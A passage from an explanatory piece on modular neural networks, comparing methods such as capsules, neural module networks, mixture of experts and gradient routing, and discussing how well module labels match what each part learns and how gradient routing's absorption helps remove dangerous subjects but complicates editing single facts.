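| Role-filler binding | The roles and fillers | Nothing, in the basic version |
| Capsules | The number of capsules and layers | What each capsule represents |
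| Neural module networks | The modules' names and often the layouts | What each module computes |
| DreamCoder | The basic operations and the problems | Which functions join the library |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | The number of experts | What each expert does |
| *EMO* | One pool of experts per document | Which documents share a pool |
| Gradient routing | The reserved weights and the labels | Where unlabelled data has its effect |

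How accurately a module's name describes its function depends on how well training enforces that function. *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) warns that experts with assigned roles may still learn heavily overlapping representations, much as "find" modules can do something other than finding. Labels that control which weights change have a more direct effect, but if a company discovers a new danger after training, the model will have no module for it.

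Even with labels, training partly determines what each reserved part of the network learns. Absorption moved Oregon into the number reserved for California for the same reason that it moved unlabelled virology into the virology module. This is useful for removing a dangerous subject, because it catches what the labels missed, but it is a problem for correcting one fact about California, because the reserved part also contains the neighbouring facts.
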